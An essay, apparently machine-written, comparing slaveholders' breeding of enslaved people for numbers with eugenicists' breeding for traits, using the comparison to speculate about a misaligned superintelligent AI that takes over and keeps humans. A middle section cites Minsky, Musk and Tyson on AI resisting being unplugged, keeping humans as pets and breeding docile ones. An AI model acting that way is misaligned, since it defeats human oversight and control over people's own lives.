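# Breeding for numbers and breeding for traits: slavery, eugenics and an AI that kept humans

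## Slavery, eugenics and the idea of an AI that keeps humans

Slaveholders in the Americas and eugenicists of the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries both tried to control who had children. Slaveholders mostly wanted more people to work or to sell, while eugenicists wanted some kinds of people to be born and others not. This difference also matters for artificial intelligence. If a very powerful AI one day had charge of the human population and did not kill it, would it want more humans, want humans of a certain sort, or not much care? The lives of two women illustrate the history.

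Rose Williams grew up enslaved in Bell County, Texas. In old age she told her story to the Works Progress Administration, a federal agency that interviewed former slaves in the 1930s, and the Texas volume is available on Project Gutenberg. The interviewers recorded such testimony in a dialect that the Texas Observer (2026) considers far too heavy, so her account is given here in standard English. A planter named Hall Hawkins bought her at auction for $525, after the auctioneer told the bidders that she would make a good breeder. About a year later, when she was around sixteen, Hawkins ordered her to live in a cabin with a man called Rufus. She thought she was there to keep house. When Rufus got into her bunk, she shoved him onto the floor and hit him over the head with a poker, and the next night she drove him off with it again. By then Hawkins's wife had explained that Rose and Rufus were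 both "portly", meaning big and sturdy, and that the master wanted portly children from them. Hawkins then told her that he had paid a lot of money for her so that she would raise him children, and that she would be whipped at the stake if she refused. She gave in. She had two children by Rufus, one of them after emancipation, and never married. Bunk's *The Rape of Rufus?*, an excerpt from a book on sexual violence against enslaved men, retells the scene from Rufus's side and argues that he had little choice either.

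Williams thought Hawkins was a good master in most other ways, because he fed people properly and did not overwork them. She did not believe he had forced Rufus on her out of meanness, but she still held it against him.

Carrie Buck was a young white woman from Charlottesville, Virginia. In 1924 her foster parents had her committed to a state institution for people whom doctors of the time labelled epileptic or "feebleminded". She had just had a baby, and later said she had become pregnant when a relative of her foster parents raped her. That year Virginia had passed a law allowing such institutions to sterilise inmates whose defects they judged hereditary. Officials picked Buck to test the law in court because her mother was already an inmate and they thought they could show the same defect in Buck's infant daughter. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1927, in *Buck v. Bell*, and the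 institution's superintendent sterilised Buck that October.

Hawkins wanted Williams to have children, while Virginia's officials wanted Buck to have no more because of what they thought her children would be like. But Hawkins also wanted the children to be portly, which shows that a slaveholder could care about the sort of child as well as the number. At least in his case, then, the contrast is partly one of emphasis.

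### Hereditary slavery and the word "eugenics"

Hawkins could count on owning any children Williams had, because slavery in the Americas passed from mother to child. Virginia put the rule into law in December 1662. The act, which the New-York Historical Society reproduces, dealt with doubts about the status of children of English fathers and Black mothers. It made every child born in the colony "bond or free only according to the condition of the mother". Under English common law, status came through the father, as Macmillan's *Document 2.4 Virginia Slave Law, 1662* points out. Under the new rule, a slaveholder who fathered a child by a woman he owned acquired another slave.

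The family history of Lulu Wilson, whose interview is in the same Texas volume as Williams's, follows the rule. Her father was free because his mother was a Creek Indian, but Lulu was a slave because her own mother was one. When her parents had no more children, the owners decided that her father was too old for breeding, set dogs on him to drive him away, and put her mother with an enslaved man. Her mother bore nineteen children. The owners sold some of them, and had the buyers come while she was out in the fields.

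The birth of an enslaved child therefore added to an owner's property much as the birth of a calf did, and owners planned on it. Not Even Past's *Economy of Slavery* describes the will of a slaveholder named Devereux, who left one of his sons a boy of nineteen, a girl of twelve and "their increase", meaning any children they would have.

Laws like Virginia's spread across the Southern colonies. The historian Emily West, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Motherhood Under American Slavery*, describes how slaveholders came to regard women both as labourers and as a source of future labourers, especially after Congress banned the import of slaves in the early nineteenth century. Enslaved women knew that slaveholders saw them this way. West quotes Mary Gaffney, who said she cheated her owner by secretly chewing cotton root, which women believed to be a contraceptive. Gaffney had no children while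 she was a slave and five afterwards.

Eugenics came later and had a different origin. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883, from a Greek term meaning "well born", as a name for the science of improving stock, and he intended it to cover people as well as animals and plants. The movement that took up the name set out to change the inherited make-up of whole populations. *The master whished to reproduce* (Aisha Djelid, 2024) cites a definition by the historian Paul Lombardo, on which eugenic practice encourages childbearing among the "most prosperous and successful" and prevents it among "the deviant, the disabled, the diseased, or the criminal", the group in which eugenicists placed Buck.

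Djelid studies forced reproduction in the American South between 1808 and 1861. She argues that slaveholders were practising something close to eugenics before the word existed, since many of them matched couples for health and strength. The difference she identifies that matters most for the comparison is that eugenicists tried to stop people they ranked as inferior from having children, while slaveholders pressed the people they owned, whom they also ranked as inferior, to have more, provided that the children would be slaves too. Slaveholders had no use for free Black people and saw no reason for them to reproduce.

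### Keepers and what they try to increase

A keeper is a person or institution that has enough power over a population to decide whether and how it reproduces. Hawkins had that power over the people enslaved on his plantation, and the state of Virginia had it over the inmates of its institutions.

Breeding for numbers means controlling reproduction to get more individuals, with little concern for which ones. Lulu Wilson's owners come close to a pure example. They replaced a man because the births had stopped, and nothing in her account suggests they minded what the children were like. Breeding for traits means controlling reproduction to make some inherited characteristics more common and others less common. Virginia was trying to do this when it sterilised Buck. A keeper can try and fail, for instance because the trait does not run in families the way the keeper supposes.

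One way to tell breeding for numbers from breeding for traits is to ask how the keeper would view an extra birth to parents it thinks poorly of. A keeper breeding for numbers would still count the birth as a gain, though perhaps a smaller one than usual, while a keeper breeding for traits would see it as a loss worth some effort to prevent. Real keepers have often wanted some of both, and in those cases it is useful to know which aim they put first when the two conflicted.

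Pronatalism is a broader term that covers any policy or pressure meant to raise the number of births. Djelid calls slaveholders pro-natalist, which is fair. But a government that pays parents an allowance for each child is also pronatalist, and it is not a keeper as long as people can ignore the money.

The "logic" of a breeding system here means what its keeper was trying to increase. Slaveholders wanted more enslaved people, and eugenicists wanted a larger share of the population to have inherited traits they favoured. A practice can have a logic in this sense without being reasonable or even working. Neither Williams, who faced a whipping, nor Buck, who faced surgery, could refuse. The comparison does not rank the two wrongs, because knowing what Hawkins or Virginia hoped to gain does not settle which woman suffered the greater injury.

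### Humans as kept animals

An AI would need a great deal of power to keep humans, and the usual account of how it might get that power starts with superintelligence, meaning a machine that far outperforms humans at practically every kind of thinking that matters. Nobody has built one yet. The worry is that such a machine might be misaligned, with aims that differ from what its makers intended. The entrepreneur Elon Musk gave an example in 2015 on a radio show hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, according to the transcript of StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*. If the machine were told to maximise human happiness, it might conclude that it should kill the unhappy, or capture everyone and inject them with dopamine and serotonin, two brain chemicals associated with feeling good. It would be following its instructions as written rather than as its makers meant them,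 without having malfunctioned or come to hate anyone.

A takeover here means that misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over human affairs. Many people who fear a takeover expect it to kill everyone. The comparison with slavery and eugenics applies only to outcomes in which people survive and the AI can decide whether they have children.

People have imagined such outcomes for more than half a century. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a feature in *Life* magazine, described a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could push a ramp against a platform and roll up it to shove a block off the top. Darrach also interviewed Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, who expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Several colleagues thought fifteen years more realistic, but all of them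 were far too early. Minsky's reasons for worry have held up better than his forecast. He feared that computers able to design better computers might start a spiral that people could not control, and that switching off a system that ran a country's economy or defence would be "like cutting off its food supply". Once the computers had control, he said, humans would live at their sufferance, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets".

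Minsky meant this as the good outcome, and the remark leaves open what the computers would want pets for. It does not mention breeding at all. (Whether even a kind owner's pet could be free is a further question.)

The 2015 conversation went further. Musk, who owned a Labrador, thought that humans would be like pet Labradors if they were lucky, and Tyson replied that the machines would domesticate us. According to Siegel (2015), *Elon Musk claims artificial intelligence will treat humans like ‘labradors’*, Tyson also said that they could get rid of the violent humans and breed the docile ones. This is breeding for traits, and it fits both halves of Lombardo's definition of eugenics, except that the desired trait is docility rather than prosperity and success. Tyson was improvising on a radio show that made room for comedy, and he does not seem to have believed it. Motherboard's *Elon Musk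 on Superintelligent Robots* reports that he and his guest, the science presenter Bill Nye, both found Musk's fears a little far-fetched. Nye asked why nobody would simply unplug the machine. Someone in the studio answered that it might not let you, a cruder version of what Minsky had told Darrach.

The pet comparison is still in use. On 3 February 2026 the computer scientist Matt Jones gave a public lecture at Gresham College in London. *Will You Be AI's Pet?* (Jones 2026), the published text, begins with his own two dogs, which eat well, see the vet and do no work. On Jones's account, their wolf ancestors drifted into domestication without being forced, by lingering near human campfires for warmth and scraps. He sees something similar in products that order groceries before they run out or use sensors to watch over old people at home, and he suspects that people will come to depend on such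 care and lose the habit of looking after themselves. He compares other arrangements to the life of a cat, which accepts food but can leave through the flap in the door, and to that of a fish, which lives in a world engineered entirely by somebody else and stays healthy only as long as nothing goes wrong with it. His remedy is "re-wilding", by which he means technology that intervenes less and leaves people more to decide, even when they decide inefficiently.

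This is far from a takeover, and an AI that only orders the shopping is not keeping humans. Jones opened the lecture series by treating fears of a superintelligent conquest as a distraction from nearer dangers such as deepfakes, and the lecture does not discuss who would control births. Still, the campfire story is a useful corrective to Minsky and Musk, because it suggests that a population could gradually and willingly come under another's care and find out only later how much it had handed over.

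Minsky, Musk and Jones all made the comparison in these conversations and lectures, but none of them mentioned breeding until Tyson raised it with Musk. Tyson assumed that the machines would care what their humans were like, which they might not. An AI that valued human labour would be closer to Hawkins, who wanted workers, though it would first need some reason to prefer humans to machines. An AI that valued particular human traits, whether docility or something stranger, would have the same kind of reason as a eugenicist to breed selectively, and one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, is roughly like this. An AI might also value neither and still have a human population, perhaps because of some leftover instruction or because getting rid of people was not worth the trouble. Slavery and eugenics may be poor guides to that last case, since slaveholders and eugenicists all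 wanted something from the births they controlled.

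## Breeding for numbers: what a birth was worth to a slaveholder

In a letter of 17 January 1819, *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Yancey*, Jefferson wrote that five small children had died in one year among the people he owned. He feared that his overseers were partly to blame because they put field work first and gave the women too little time to look after their children. The labour of "a breeding woman" was "no object" to him, he wrote, and a child raised every two years brought more profit than the crop of the best labouring man. He asked Yancey to impress on the overseers that the priority was "not their labor, but their increase".

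Seventeen months later, Jefferson made the same comparison to his son-in-law in *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to John Wayles Eppes*, dated 30 June 1820. He wrote that he knew of no error "more consuming to an estate" than stocking farms almost entirely with men. He counted a woman's children as "an addition to the capital", while the product of a man's work disappeared in consumption. In 1819 he had written of a child *raised* every two years, but in 1820 he wrote of a woman who "brings" a child every two years. The 1819 condition was much harder to meet because so many enslaved children died young.

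Within a month, on 29 July 1820, Jefferson accepted a loan from Eppes that he would repay two years later with enslaved people from his Bedford estate, for the benefit of his grandson Francis. He wanted the group to include children in the usual proportion. Jefferson thought that if Francis received only adult workers, he would get used to the income and forget that they would age and die, with "no successors to supply their places".

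### The rear-or-buy rule

A slaveholder who wanted another worker could buy one or rear one. If he cared only about money, he would rear children when the expected cost of rearing each surviving worker was below the purchase price. The rearing cost included food and clothing, the work the mother missed around the birth, interest on all of this until the child could work, and spending on children who died.

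The round numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose each pregnancy costs the owner $50 in lost work. The child then costs $20 a year, after subtracting what its chores bring in, until it becomes a worker at twelve. That age is roughly right for Jefferson, who told Eppes that children of twelve or thirteen were of real value on a farm. He put some to work sooner. According to *Extract from Thomas Jefferson's Farm Book*, from about 1801, children under ten served as nurses, and from ten to sixteen the boys made nails and the girls spun.

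The spending adds up to $290. But the owner could have lent that money out or bought land with it, and the earliest spending took the longest to earn a return. At 8 per cent interest, the $50 of lost work grows to about $126 by the child's twelfth birthday, and the total to about $505.

Child deaths raise the cost of each worker. Suppose for simplicity that children who die do so soon after birth, so the owner loses the mother's work but pays no upkeep. If a quarter of them die, he needs four pregnancies for every three workers, and the cost per worker rises to $547. If half die, he needs two pregnancies for each worker, and the cost is $631. Deaths at later ages would cost him more, since he would have fed those children for years.

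In symbols, let L be the mother's lost work, k the yearly upkeep, s the share of children who survive, r the interest rate and T the age at which work begins. Then:

rearing cost per surviving worker = (L / s) × (1 + r)^T + k × [(1 + r)^T − 1] / r

| What the owner counts | Cost per surviving worker |
|---|---|
| Upkeep and lost work only | $290 |
| With interest at 8 per cent | $505 |
| Interest at 8 per cent, a quarter of children die | $547 |
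| Interest at 8 per cent, half of children die | $631 |
| Interest at 12 per cent, a quarter of children die | $742 |

If a twelve-year-old worker costs $600 to buy, rearing one is cheaper when a quarter of the children die, but buying is cheaper when half die. For an indebted owner who pays 12 per cent interest, buying is cheaper at either death rate.

The relevant price is the one the owner expects when the child is grown, which may be very different from the price at birth. A girl is also worth more to the owner than her own labour, since she may have children. The rule doesn't require the alternative to be another person, so a later section applies it to machines.

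Prices for enslaved people were high by the end of American slavery. The economist Jenny Bourne estimates that the nearly four million people enslaved in the United States just before the Civil War had a market value of $3.1 billion to $3.6 billion. That is an average of very roughly $800 to $900 each, including infants and the old.

### Conrad and Meyer's estimates

In 1958 the economists Alfred Conrad and John Meyer published a calculation of this kind using historical data. They were answering Ulrich Phillips, a historian and apologist for slavery, who had argued in 1905 that slaves had become too expensive to be profitable. As Sutch (2018) explains in *The Economics of African American Slavery*, Phillips had missed that the price of an enslaved woman reflected both the cotton she could help grow and the children she was likely to have, whether her owner sold them or kept them. Hawkins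 paid for both when he bought Rose Williams.

Conrad and Meyer therefore calculated the returns on men and women separately. For a man, they compared the value of the cotton he would produce over his lifetime with his price, his keep and the cost of the land he worked. For a woman, they added the "saleable children" she would bear. They estimated the yearly return on a man at 4.5 to 6.5 per cent on typical land, about 8 per cent on somewhat better land, and over 10 per cent on the rich river soils of Mississippi. They estimated the return on a woman at 7 to 8 per cent. Other investments of the time paid 6 to 8 per cent or less.

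This gives Jefferson some support, since the return on women is higher than the return on men on ordinary land, though lower on the best cotton land. But the comparison is inexact, because a rate of return is a percentage of the purchase price, while Jefferson was comparing the profit from one person with the profit from another. Later work has also narrowed the gap. Sutch thinks Conrad and Meyer probably underestimated the return on men, and his best guess for the whole South is 6 to 8 per cent. In 1964 Edward Saraydar estimated a much lower return of zero to 1.5 per cent on male field hands, but Sutch and other economists rejected his estimate.

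A more basic problem is that these figures don't measure how hard owners pushed women to have children. In a working market, buyers bid up the price of anything unusually profitable until it returns about the same as other investments. Conrad and Meyer knew this, and wrote that a normal profit was more or less guaranteed. A return of 7 or 8 per cent therefore shows that buyers had included the value of the expected children in the price they paid for women.

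Sutch studied a sample of more than 5,000 farms and plantations from the 1860 census and found very high fertility. In the older states, which sold people to the newer cotton states, an enslaved woman who lived through her childbearing years would have had about seven surviving children on average. South Carolina's rate was close to the highest recorded anywhere. Sutch points out that these rates do not prove that owners interfered much, because good food and early marriage could have produced them.

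Sutch's stronger evidence is the ratio of women to men. An owner gained by having more children for the money he spent on adult workers, which did not require more children per woman. Since women worked in the fields too, he could keep more women and fewer men, as Jefferson had advised. Excluding farms with no women, Sutch found 1.3 women for every man in the selling states. Among the larger farms there, a third had more than 1.5 women per man, and 17 per cent had at least two. Farms with a higher proportion of women had more children per adult, though women on the balanced farms had somewhat more children each.

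That fits breeding for numbers well, but owners may not have planned all of it. Teenage boys were 50% more likely than girls to be sold during the 1850s, so a farm could end up short of men because the owner had sold them. Some of the women may also have had husbands on neighbouring farms. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman thought such marriages were quite common, but Ann Patton Malone found little evidence of them in Louisiana.

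The evidence is clearer that owners profited from the births, whether or not they had planned them. The median age at sale for people from the selling states was sixteen. By then an owner had paid most of the cost of raising them, and the buyer could put them to work immediately. Conrad and Meyer concluded that enslaved people were probably the most important product on the worn-out soils of the older states.

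### Planters who preferred to buy

In the British Caribbean, by contrast, buying a slave usually cost less than raising one. Kenneth Morgan (2006), in *Slave Women and Reproduction in Jamaica, c.1776–1834*, describes planters before 1807 comparing the cost of buying adult and adolescent Africans with the cost of rearing children, and regarding purchase as a necessity. Sheridan (1983), in *The Slave Trade to Jamaica, 1702-1808*, agrees that Jamaican planters generally paid more to raise a slave than to buy one off a ship.

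By Sheridan's figures, planters brought some 575,000 enslaved people to Jamaica during the eighteenth century, but the island's enslaved population grew by only about 250,000. The rest of the arrivals made up for an excess of deaths over births, which Sheridan attributes to overwork, hunger, accidents, brutal punishment and the low price of replacements. Morgan reports that in the middle of the century about half the enslaved women in the British Caribbean had no children, compared with a tenth in the United States.

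Ships bound for Jamaica carried far more men than women, about nine to five in one set of 121 cargoes. Sheridan says that planters preferred young men to women whom pregnancy and child care would periodically take from the fields, but also that African traders offered fewer women for sale because women were valued in Africa as farmers and wives. Prices are therefore better evidence of how planters valued births. Paton (2007), in *Enslaved women and slavery before and after 1807*, notes that Caribbean buyers paid more for men even though any child a woman had would belong to the buyer, so they evidently did not expect much from the children.

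The diaries of Thomas Thistlewood, a Jamaican planter, suggest why. Paton reports that Thistlewood recorded 153 pregnancies over thirty-seven years, and 121 ended in a live birth. At least 51 of those children died before the age of seven, and only 15 are certain to have reached it. Even if every child whose fate is unknown survived to seven, 42 per cent died before that age. In the invented example, losses on that scale would bring the rearing cost close to $600. If the children whose fates are unknown died as often as the others, the cost would be over $900.

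### The end of the slave trade

From the 1770s planters and colonial governments worried about the falling number of enslaved people, and from 1788 British abolitionists threatened to cut off the supply of Africans. Turner's *Home-grown Slaves* (2011) traces how Jamaican planters responded by changing women's work and punishments in the hope of more births. A Jamaican law of 1792 exempted women with six living children from hard labour. The Leeward Islands' slave code of 1798, which Paton describes as an explicit response to population decline, limited women to light work from the fifth month of pregnancy. On some estates in Barbados, Jamaica and the Leewards, a mother received cash once her baby had lived for a month, and a bonus at Christmas.

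Planters still bought more people than ever. British ships carried over 400,000 Africans across the Atlantic in the 1790s, the peak of the trade, and Jamaica alone imported about 144,000 between 1791 and 1800. This fits the rear-or-buy rule, because a planter in 1792 who expected Parliament to end the trade had good reason both to buy workers and to rear children. He could still buy a grown worker that year, and a baby born that year would be ready for the fields in about 1804, when he might no longer be able to buy one.

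The enslaved population kept shrinking after the ban took effect, although the rule should have pushed planters strongly towards rearing children. Paton finds that planters got more sugar and other crops out of each worker than before. She blames the pressure to bring in each season's crop, which always outweighed the long-term interest in keeping people healthy. Many estates were heavily in debt, and slavery no longer looked secure.

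Debt and the prospect of emancipation both make rearing a child less profitable. Debt raises the interest rate, and a planter who thinks Parliament may free the child before it can work has to discount the whole investment. In the worked example, a one-in-three chance of emancipation just before the twelfth birthday, with no compensation, raises the cost from $547 to about $820. So the planters may not have been ignoring their interests as badly as it seems, because those interests depended less on children than the abolitionists had hoped.

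Perhaps the best test is what planters did after slavery ended. In 1834 Britain replaced slavery with "apprenticeship", which obliged former slaves to keep working for their old owners for some years but left newborn children free, so a birth no longer added to a planter's property. Paton describes many planters trying to send mothers who had earned lighter duties back to the cane fields. In May 1836 four Jamaican women, each with between six and ten children, came before a magistrate for refusing to go. He offered them lighter tasks and sentenced the three who still refused to seven days' solitary confinement. Planters also knew that apprenticeship was temporary, which gave them another reason to get as much work as they could right away, but the lighter duties had still depended on what the children were worth.

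West and Shearer (2017), in *Fertility control, shared nurturing, and dual exploitation*, argue that colonial slaveholders in North America also saw women mainly as labourers, because they could easily buy more Africans. But some took an interest in births long before Congress's ban on imports took effect in 1808. In a passage reproduced by UNC Libraries, the historian Jennifer Morgan describes an observer in North Carolina in 1737 who wrote that planters there considered many children the greatest riches. The observer said that if an enslaved woman had none within a year or two, planters made her take a second man, then a third, up to a fifth or more.

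### How slaveholders tried to get more births

Rewards were the gentlest method. West and Shearer describe American slaveholders giving material benefits to women who had many children and withholding them from women who had none. Paton doubts that the Caribbean payments changed many women's minds or saved many babies. She thinks they reveal more about the planters, who assumed that women could control low fertility and infant deaths and that a little money would fix both. She gives more weight to the reductions in work, although planters often ignored the rules about pregnancy and few women had the six living children that Jamaican law required for a reduction.

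Some American planters' written rules gave pregnant women lighter work. One set, quoted in the University of Texas at Austin's *The Economics of Slavery*, moved women who were five months pregnant into the "suckler's gang", a slower group that included the old and infirm, and forbade them to plough or lift. After a birth, owners gave women work they could do with a baby beside them. Cato Carter, quoted by West and Shearer, carried thread as a boy to nursing mothers, who had to spin seven or eight "cuts" of it a day or be whipped. Every morning the babies went up to the big house so that the owners could check how they were dressed because, Carter explained, there was money tied up in them.

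Slaveholders also interfered with childbearing more directly. Caribbean planters believed, with some reason, that breastfeeding for two years or so delayed the next pregnancy, so they pressed women to wean at about twelve months. Women resisted vigorously and mostly won. But as late as the apprenticeship years, a magistrate had Nancy Cowan locked in a plantation cell every night for a fortnight, partly for refusing to wean a child of twenty-nine months. American owners also hired doctors to treat infertility and supervise births. Commonplace's *Enslaved Bodies, Enslaved Selves*, a review of a book by the historian Marie Jenkins Schwartz, notes that these doctors put the mother's life and her ability to have more children ahead of the unborn child's life. An owner following the rear-or-buy rule would have told them to do the same, since a newborn had cost him little so far and the mother might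 have several more.

Historians disagree about how often owners forced couples together. Djelid thinks many did. West and Shearer call the evidence fairly scant and believe it happened only occasionally. Besides Rose Williams, they discuss Mary Gaffney, whose owner whipped her when she would not let the man he had chosen touch her. Owners needed such force less where women married early anyway, and they also had less direct ways to apply pressure. A woman without children was more likely to be sold away from her family and friends, because buyers and sellers both valued future offspring. Sutch argues that a woman's best protection against sexual abuse by an owner bent on breeding was to marry young and have many children within the marriage.

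Even so, there was a great deal that owners could not control. Gaffney's owner never found out about her cotton root. Lou Smith's mother knew a woman whose owner had sold three of her children when they were a year or two old. When the fourth was two months old, the woman gave it something from a bottle. It died, and nobody told the owner.

### Field work against pregnancy

Slaveholders wanted enslaved women both to work in the fields and to bear children, but the harder a woman worked, the less likely she was to raise a healthy child. Paton and Kenneth Morgan both put much of the blame for Jamaica's miscarriages and infant deaths on the exhausting work of growing sugar and on poor food. In the North American colonies, while slaveholders could still easily import enslaved people, they gave women little rest around childbirth, and West and Shearer report that rates of stillbirth and of infant,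 child and maternal death often exceeded 50 per cent.

Jefferson believed there was no real conflict. He told Yancey that providence had "made our interests & our duties coincide perfectly", so an owner who spared mothers for the sake of their children would also be richer for it. The worked example shows when this holds. Suppose an owner can either spare pregnant women, losing $50 of work from each and a quarter of the children, or keep them in the field longer, losing $20 of work from each but half of the children. Interest is 8 per cent as before, and the gains are counted at the child's twelfth birthday.

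If a twelve-year-old sells for $600, the owner makes about $39 per pregnancy by sparing the mother and about $60 by working her harder, even though twice as many children die. At $1,000, he makes about $339 by sparing her and about $260 by working her harder. The two policies break even at roughly $680, so on these numbers the owner's financial interest matches his duty to spare her only when the price is higher than that. The figures are invented, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them. When grown children are worth more, an owner loses more if a child dies, so he will give up more of the mother's work to prevent it.

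This helps to explain why high infant mortality accompanied cheap slave imports in the colonies and the Caribbean, and why Jefferson could sound humane in 1819, eleven years after the import ban. It may also explain his trouble with the overseers. Jefferson or his heirs would profit from a child in a dozen years, but an overseer had to bring in this year's crop and might be working somewhere else by then.

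### What the calculation left out

Under the rear-or-buy rule, it didn't matter who the parents were. The North Carolina planters of 1737 replaced the man when no baby came, and seem to have cared only whether he could father children. Caribbean planters did care about couples' conduct, and the Leeward Islands code of 1798 required them to make each person in a relationship choose a single husband or wife. But their aim was still to raise numbers, because they thought promiscuity kept the birth rate down.

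A slaveholder breeding for numbers also didn't much care which child was born. Jamaican law counted six living children whether or not they were clever, docile or strong. A sickly child was worth less to a slaveholder than a healthy one, but still worth having if it would bring in more than it cost to rear. Some enslavers also chose parents for strength, which is closer to breeding for traits.

Enslaved people's welfare mattered in this calculation only where it affected their survival or output. Jefferson mentioned moral considerations as well as self-interested ones when he wrote about the five children, and he may have meant it, but an owner with no moral concern would have given Yancey the same instructions. Keeping a family together had no value in the calculation unless separation made people work less or have fewer children. The economist Stephen Crawford, whose figures Sutch cites,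 estimated from former slaves' accounts that a child had about a one-in-five chance of being sold away from its family by age sixteen.

Slaveholders gave little weight to a pregnant woman's pain. *Exploitation through Reproductive Labor*, from the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative, reports that when they wanted to whip her, they sometimes made her dig a hole in the ground and lie face down over it, so that the blows would not harm the child.

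## Breeding for traits: how eugenicists tried to change a population

Francis Galton put prices on babies too. In a 1901 lecture, reprinted in *Essays in eugenics* (Galton 1909), he cited the statistician William Farr's estimate that a baby born to the wife of an Essex labourer was worth £5. Farr added up what the child would probably earn and subtracted the cost of keeping it in childhood and old age, much as slaveholders did. Galton was interested in how much this value varied from child to child. He thought a baby from the highest class of ability would be worth thousands of pounds, and that England should buy such babies if anyone could recognise and sell them.

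Galton ranked people by "civic worth", which covered character, energy, intellect and physical strength. He assumed that it followed a bell curve, as height does, and divided the curve into lettered classes. The top 35 people in every 10,000 made up class V. To show that the classes matched real people, he compared them with Charles Booth's survey of London. Booth's criminals, loafers and casual workers corresponded to Galton's lowest classes, and everyone above the lower middle class to his highest. Booth had sorted Londoners largely by how they earned their living, so Galton was treating a person's place in the labour market as a sign of inborn quality. Later eugenicists did the same, with far worse results.

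Positive eugenics means encouraging births among people judged superior, and negative eugenics means preventing births among people judged inferior. Galton wanted both, but he thought only the negative kind needed force. In *Memories of My Life* he complained that critics accused him of planning compulsory marriages, "as in breeding animals". He expected public opinion to encourage the marriages he wanted, through honours for healthy, capable and large families and a general feeling that people of good stock lowered themselves by marrying into worse. In *Eugenics* (Galton 1905) he hoped that the idea would eventually enter the national conscience "like a new religion". He wanted "stern compulsion" to stop people with serious lunacy or feeble-mindedness, and habitual criminals and paupers, from having children. By Farr's figures even a labourer's baby was a small gain, but Galton was concerned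 with traits rather than numbers and saw a pauper's baby as a loss worth preventing.

*Eugenics* (Galton 1904), a paper Galton read to the Sociological Society, defines the subject as the science of "all influences that improve the inborn qualities of a race" and then discusses what counts as improvement. Galton knew that this could depend on who was doing the breeding. He remarked in his memoirs that very intelligent dogs have little "value as slaves", because they go off on errands of their own and despise a sportsman who keeps missing. He supposed that this was why nobody had tried to breed dogs for intelligence.

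### The planned births at Oneida

John Humphrey Noyes tried positive eugenics before Galton named it. He led a Christian commune at Oneida, New York, whose members believed they could live free of sin in this world. For years they had used birth control to keep births rare. In the late 1860s Noyes came to hope that religious devotion might be hereditary, and from 1869 to 1879 the commune had children according to a plan.

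Members who wanted to become parents needed approval from Noyes and his senior associates, and for a time from a formal committee, which could accept or refuse a proposed couple or suggest another. Fifty-three women and thirty-eight men took part. The women signed a statement that they belonged first to God and then to Noyes as God's representative. Fifty-eight children were born. Noyes, who was in his late fifties when the scheme began, fathered at least nine of them. Some accounts give the number of children as forty-five, probably because they leave out unplanned births.

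Members could leave Oneida, so Noyes was a much weaker keeper than Hawkins. But a woman who stayed needed the leaders' approval to have a child with a man she chose.

Two members of the Noyes family reported in the 1920s that far fewer of the children had died than life tables predicted. This is weak evidence about heredity, because the children grew up in a communal children's house with plenty of food and attention, and Oneida had no group of unselected children raised in the same conditions. Noyes had chosen the parents for their spirituality, and low mortality wasn't the result he was after. The commune broke up in about 1881, when the oldest of the children were around eleven. Noyes's son Pierrepont, one of the planned children, is remembered for running Oneida Limited, the tableware company that succeeded the commune.

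### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders use a short formula to predict how far selection will move an average:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the gap between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, in that population, that is due to genetic differences. Strictly, the formula uses only the part of those differences that passes reliably from parent to child. The response is the gap between the children's average and the old population average. If the parents average 10 points above the population and heritability is 0.4, their children should average about 4 points above it (0.4 × 10). The parents' other 6 points came from schooling, luck and other things that children don't inherit.

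Galton had already worked out the pattern for his lettered classes, assuming that people always married within their class. Of every 35 children with two parents in class V, only 6 would reach V, and the typical child would fall in T, two classes down. The odds were much lower for children of parents just above average, of whom about 3 in 2,500 would reach V. But there were so few V parents that they would produce only 6 of the 34 V children in the next generation, while the other 28 would come from parents in lower classes.

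This made positive eugenics slow. As an invented example, suppose a trait is measured like IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and that like marries like, as Galton assumed. If the top tenth of couples have 50 per cent more children than everyone else, the selection differential, weighted by births, is about 1.25 points. With a heritability of 0.4, the next generation's average rises by half a point. Barring the bottom 2 per cent from having children would raise it by only about 0.3 points.

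The political scientist James Flynn found that average IQ scores in the United States rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century. Genes could not have changed that fast. The usual explanations are schooling and health, but whatever the cause was, it raised scores more in two or three years than a policy on this scale would have in a generation.

Eugenicists worried more that selection was already working against the traits they valued. The statistician R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of modern genetics, thought that civilisations declined because their ablest classes had too few children. In *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*, Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues (2021) describe his remedy, a system of family allowances generous enough that having children would no longer make able people poorer. They add that later data did not support the simple link between high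 IQ and small families on which Fisher's fear depended.

### Sterilisation by law

American eugenicists had more success with negative eugenics. Indiana passed the first sterilisation law in 1907, but courts struck down several of the early statutes. In 1922 Harry Laughlin, who ran the Eugenics Record Office on Long Island day to day, published a model law he had drafted to survive court challenges. It covered the "socially inadequate", which Laughlin defined as people who persistently failed to be useful members of society, whatever the cause. His list included the feeble-minded, the insane, criminals, epileptics, drunkards, the blind, the deaf, the deformed, and dependants such as orphans, tramps and paupers. A state eugenicist would identify those likely to have inadequate children, and a court would order their sterilisation.

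Virginia based its 1924 law on Laughlin's draft, and he gave written evidence against Carrie Buck without meeting her. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for an eight-to-one majority of the Supreme Court, declared that "three generations of imbeciles are enough", counting Buck, her mother and her baby. According to Cohen's *Imbeciles*, the line became a battle cry for the movement. The evidence against the baby, then about seven months old, was that a social worker thought she did not look quite normal. The girl, Vivian, later made her school's honour roll before dying of an illness at eight.

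The German government passed its own sterilisation law in July 1933, less than six months after Hitler took power. It named nine conditions, including congenital feeble-mindedness, schizophrenia, epilepsy, hereditary blindness and severe alcoholism. Doctors had to report patients with any of these. A "hereditary health court" of one judge and two doctors then decided whether to order sterilisation, and the police could bring in anyone who refused. Sweden's first law took effect in 1935. Swedish officials relied less on physical force, but they often made sterilisation a condition of leaving an institution or getting an abortion.

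| Country | Main period | People sterilised | Per 10,000 people in the mid-1930s |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1907 to the 1970s | 60,000 to 70,000 | about 5 |
| Germany | 1934 to 1945 | about 400,000 | about 60 |
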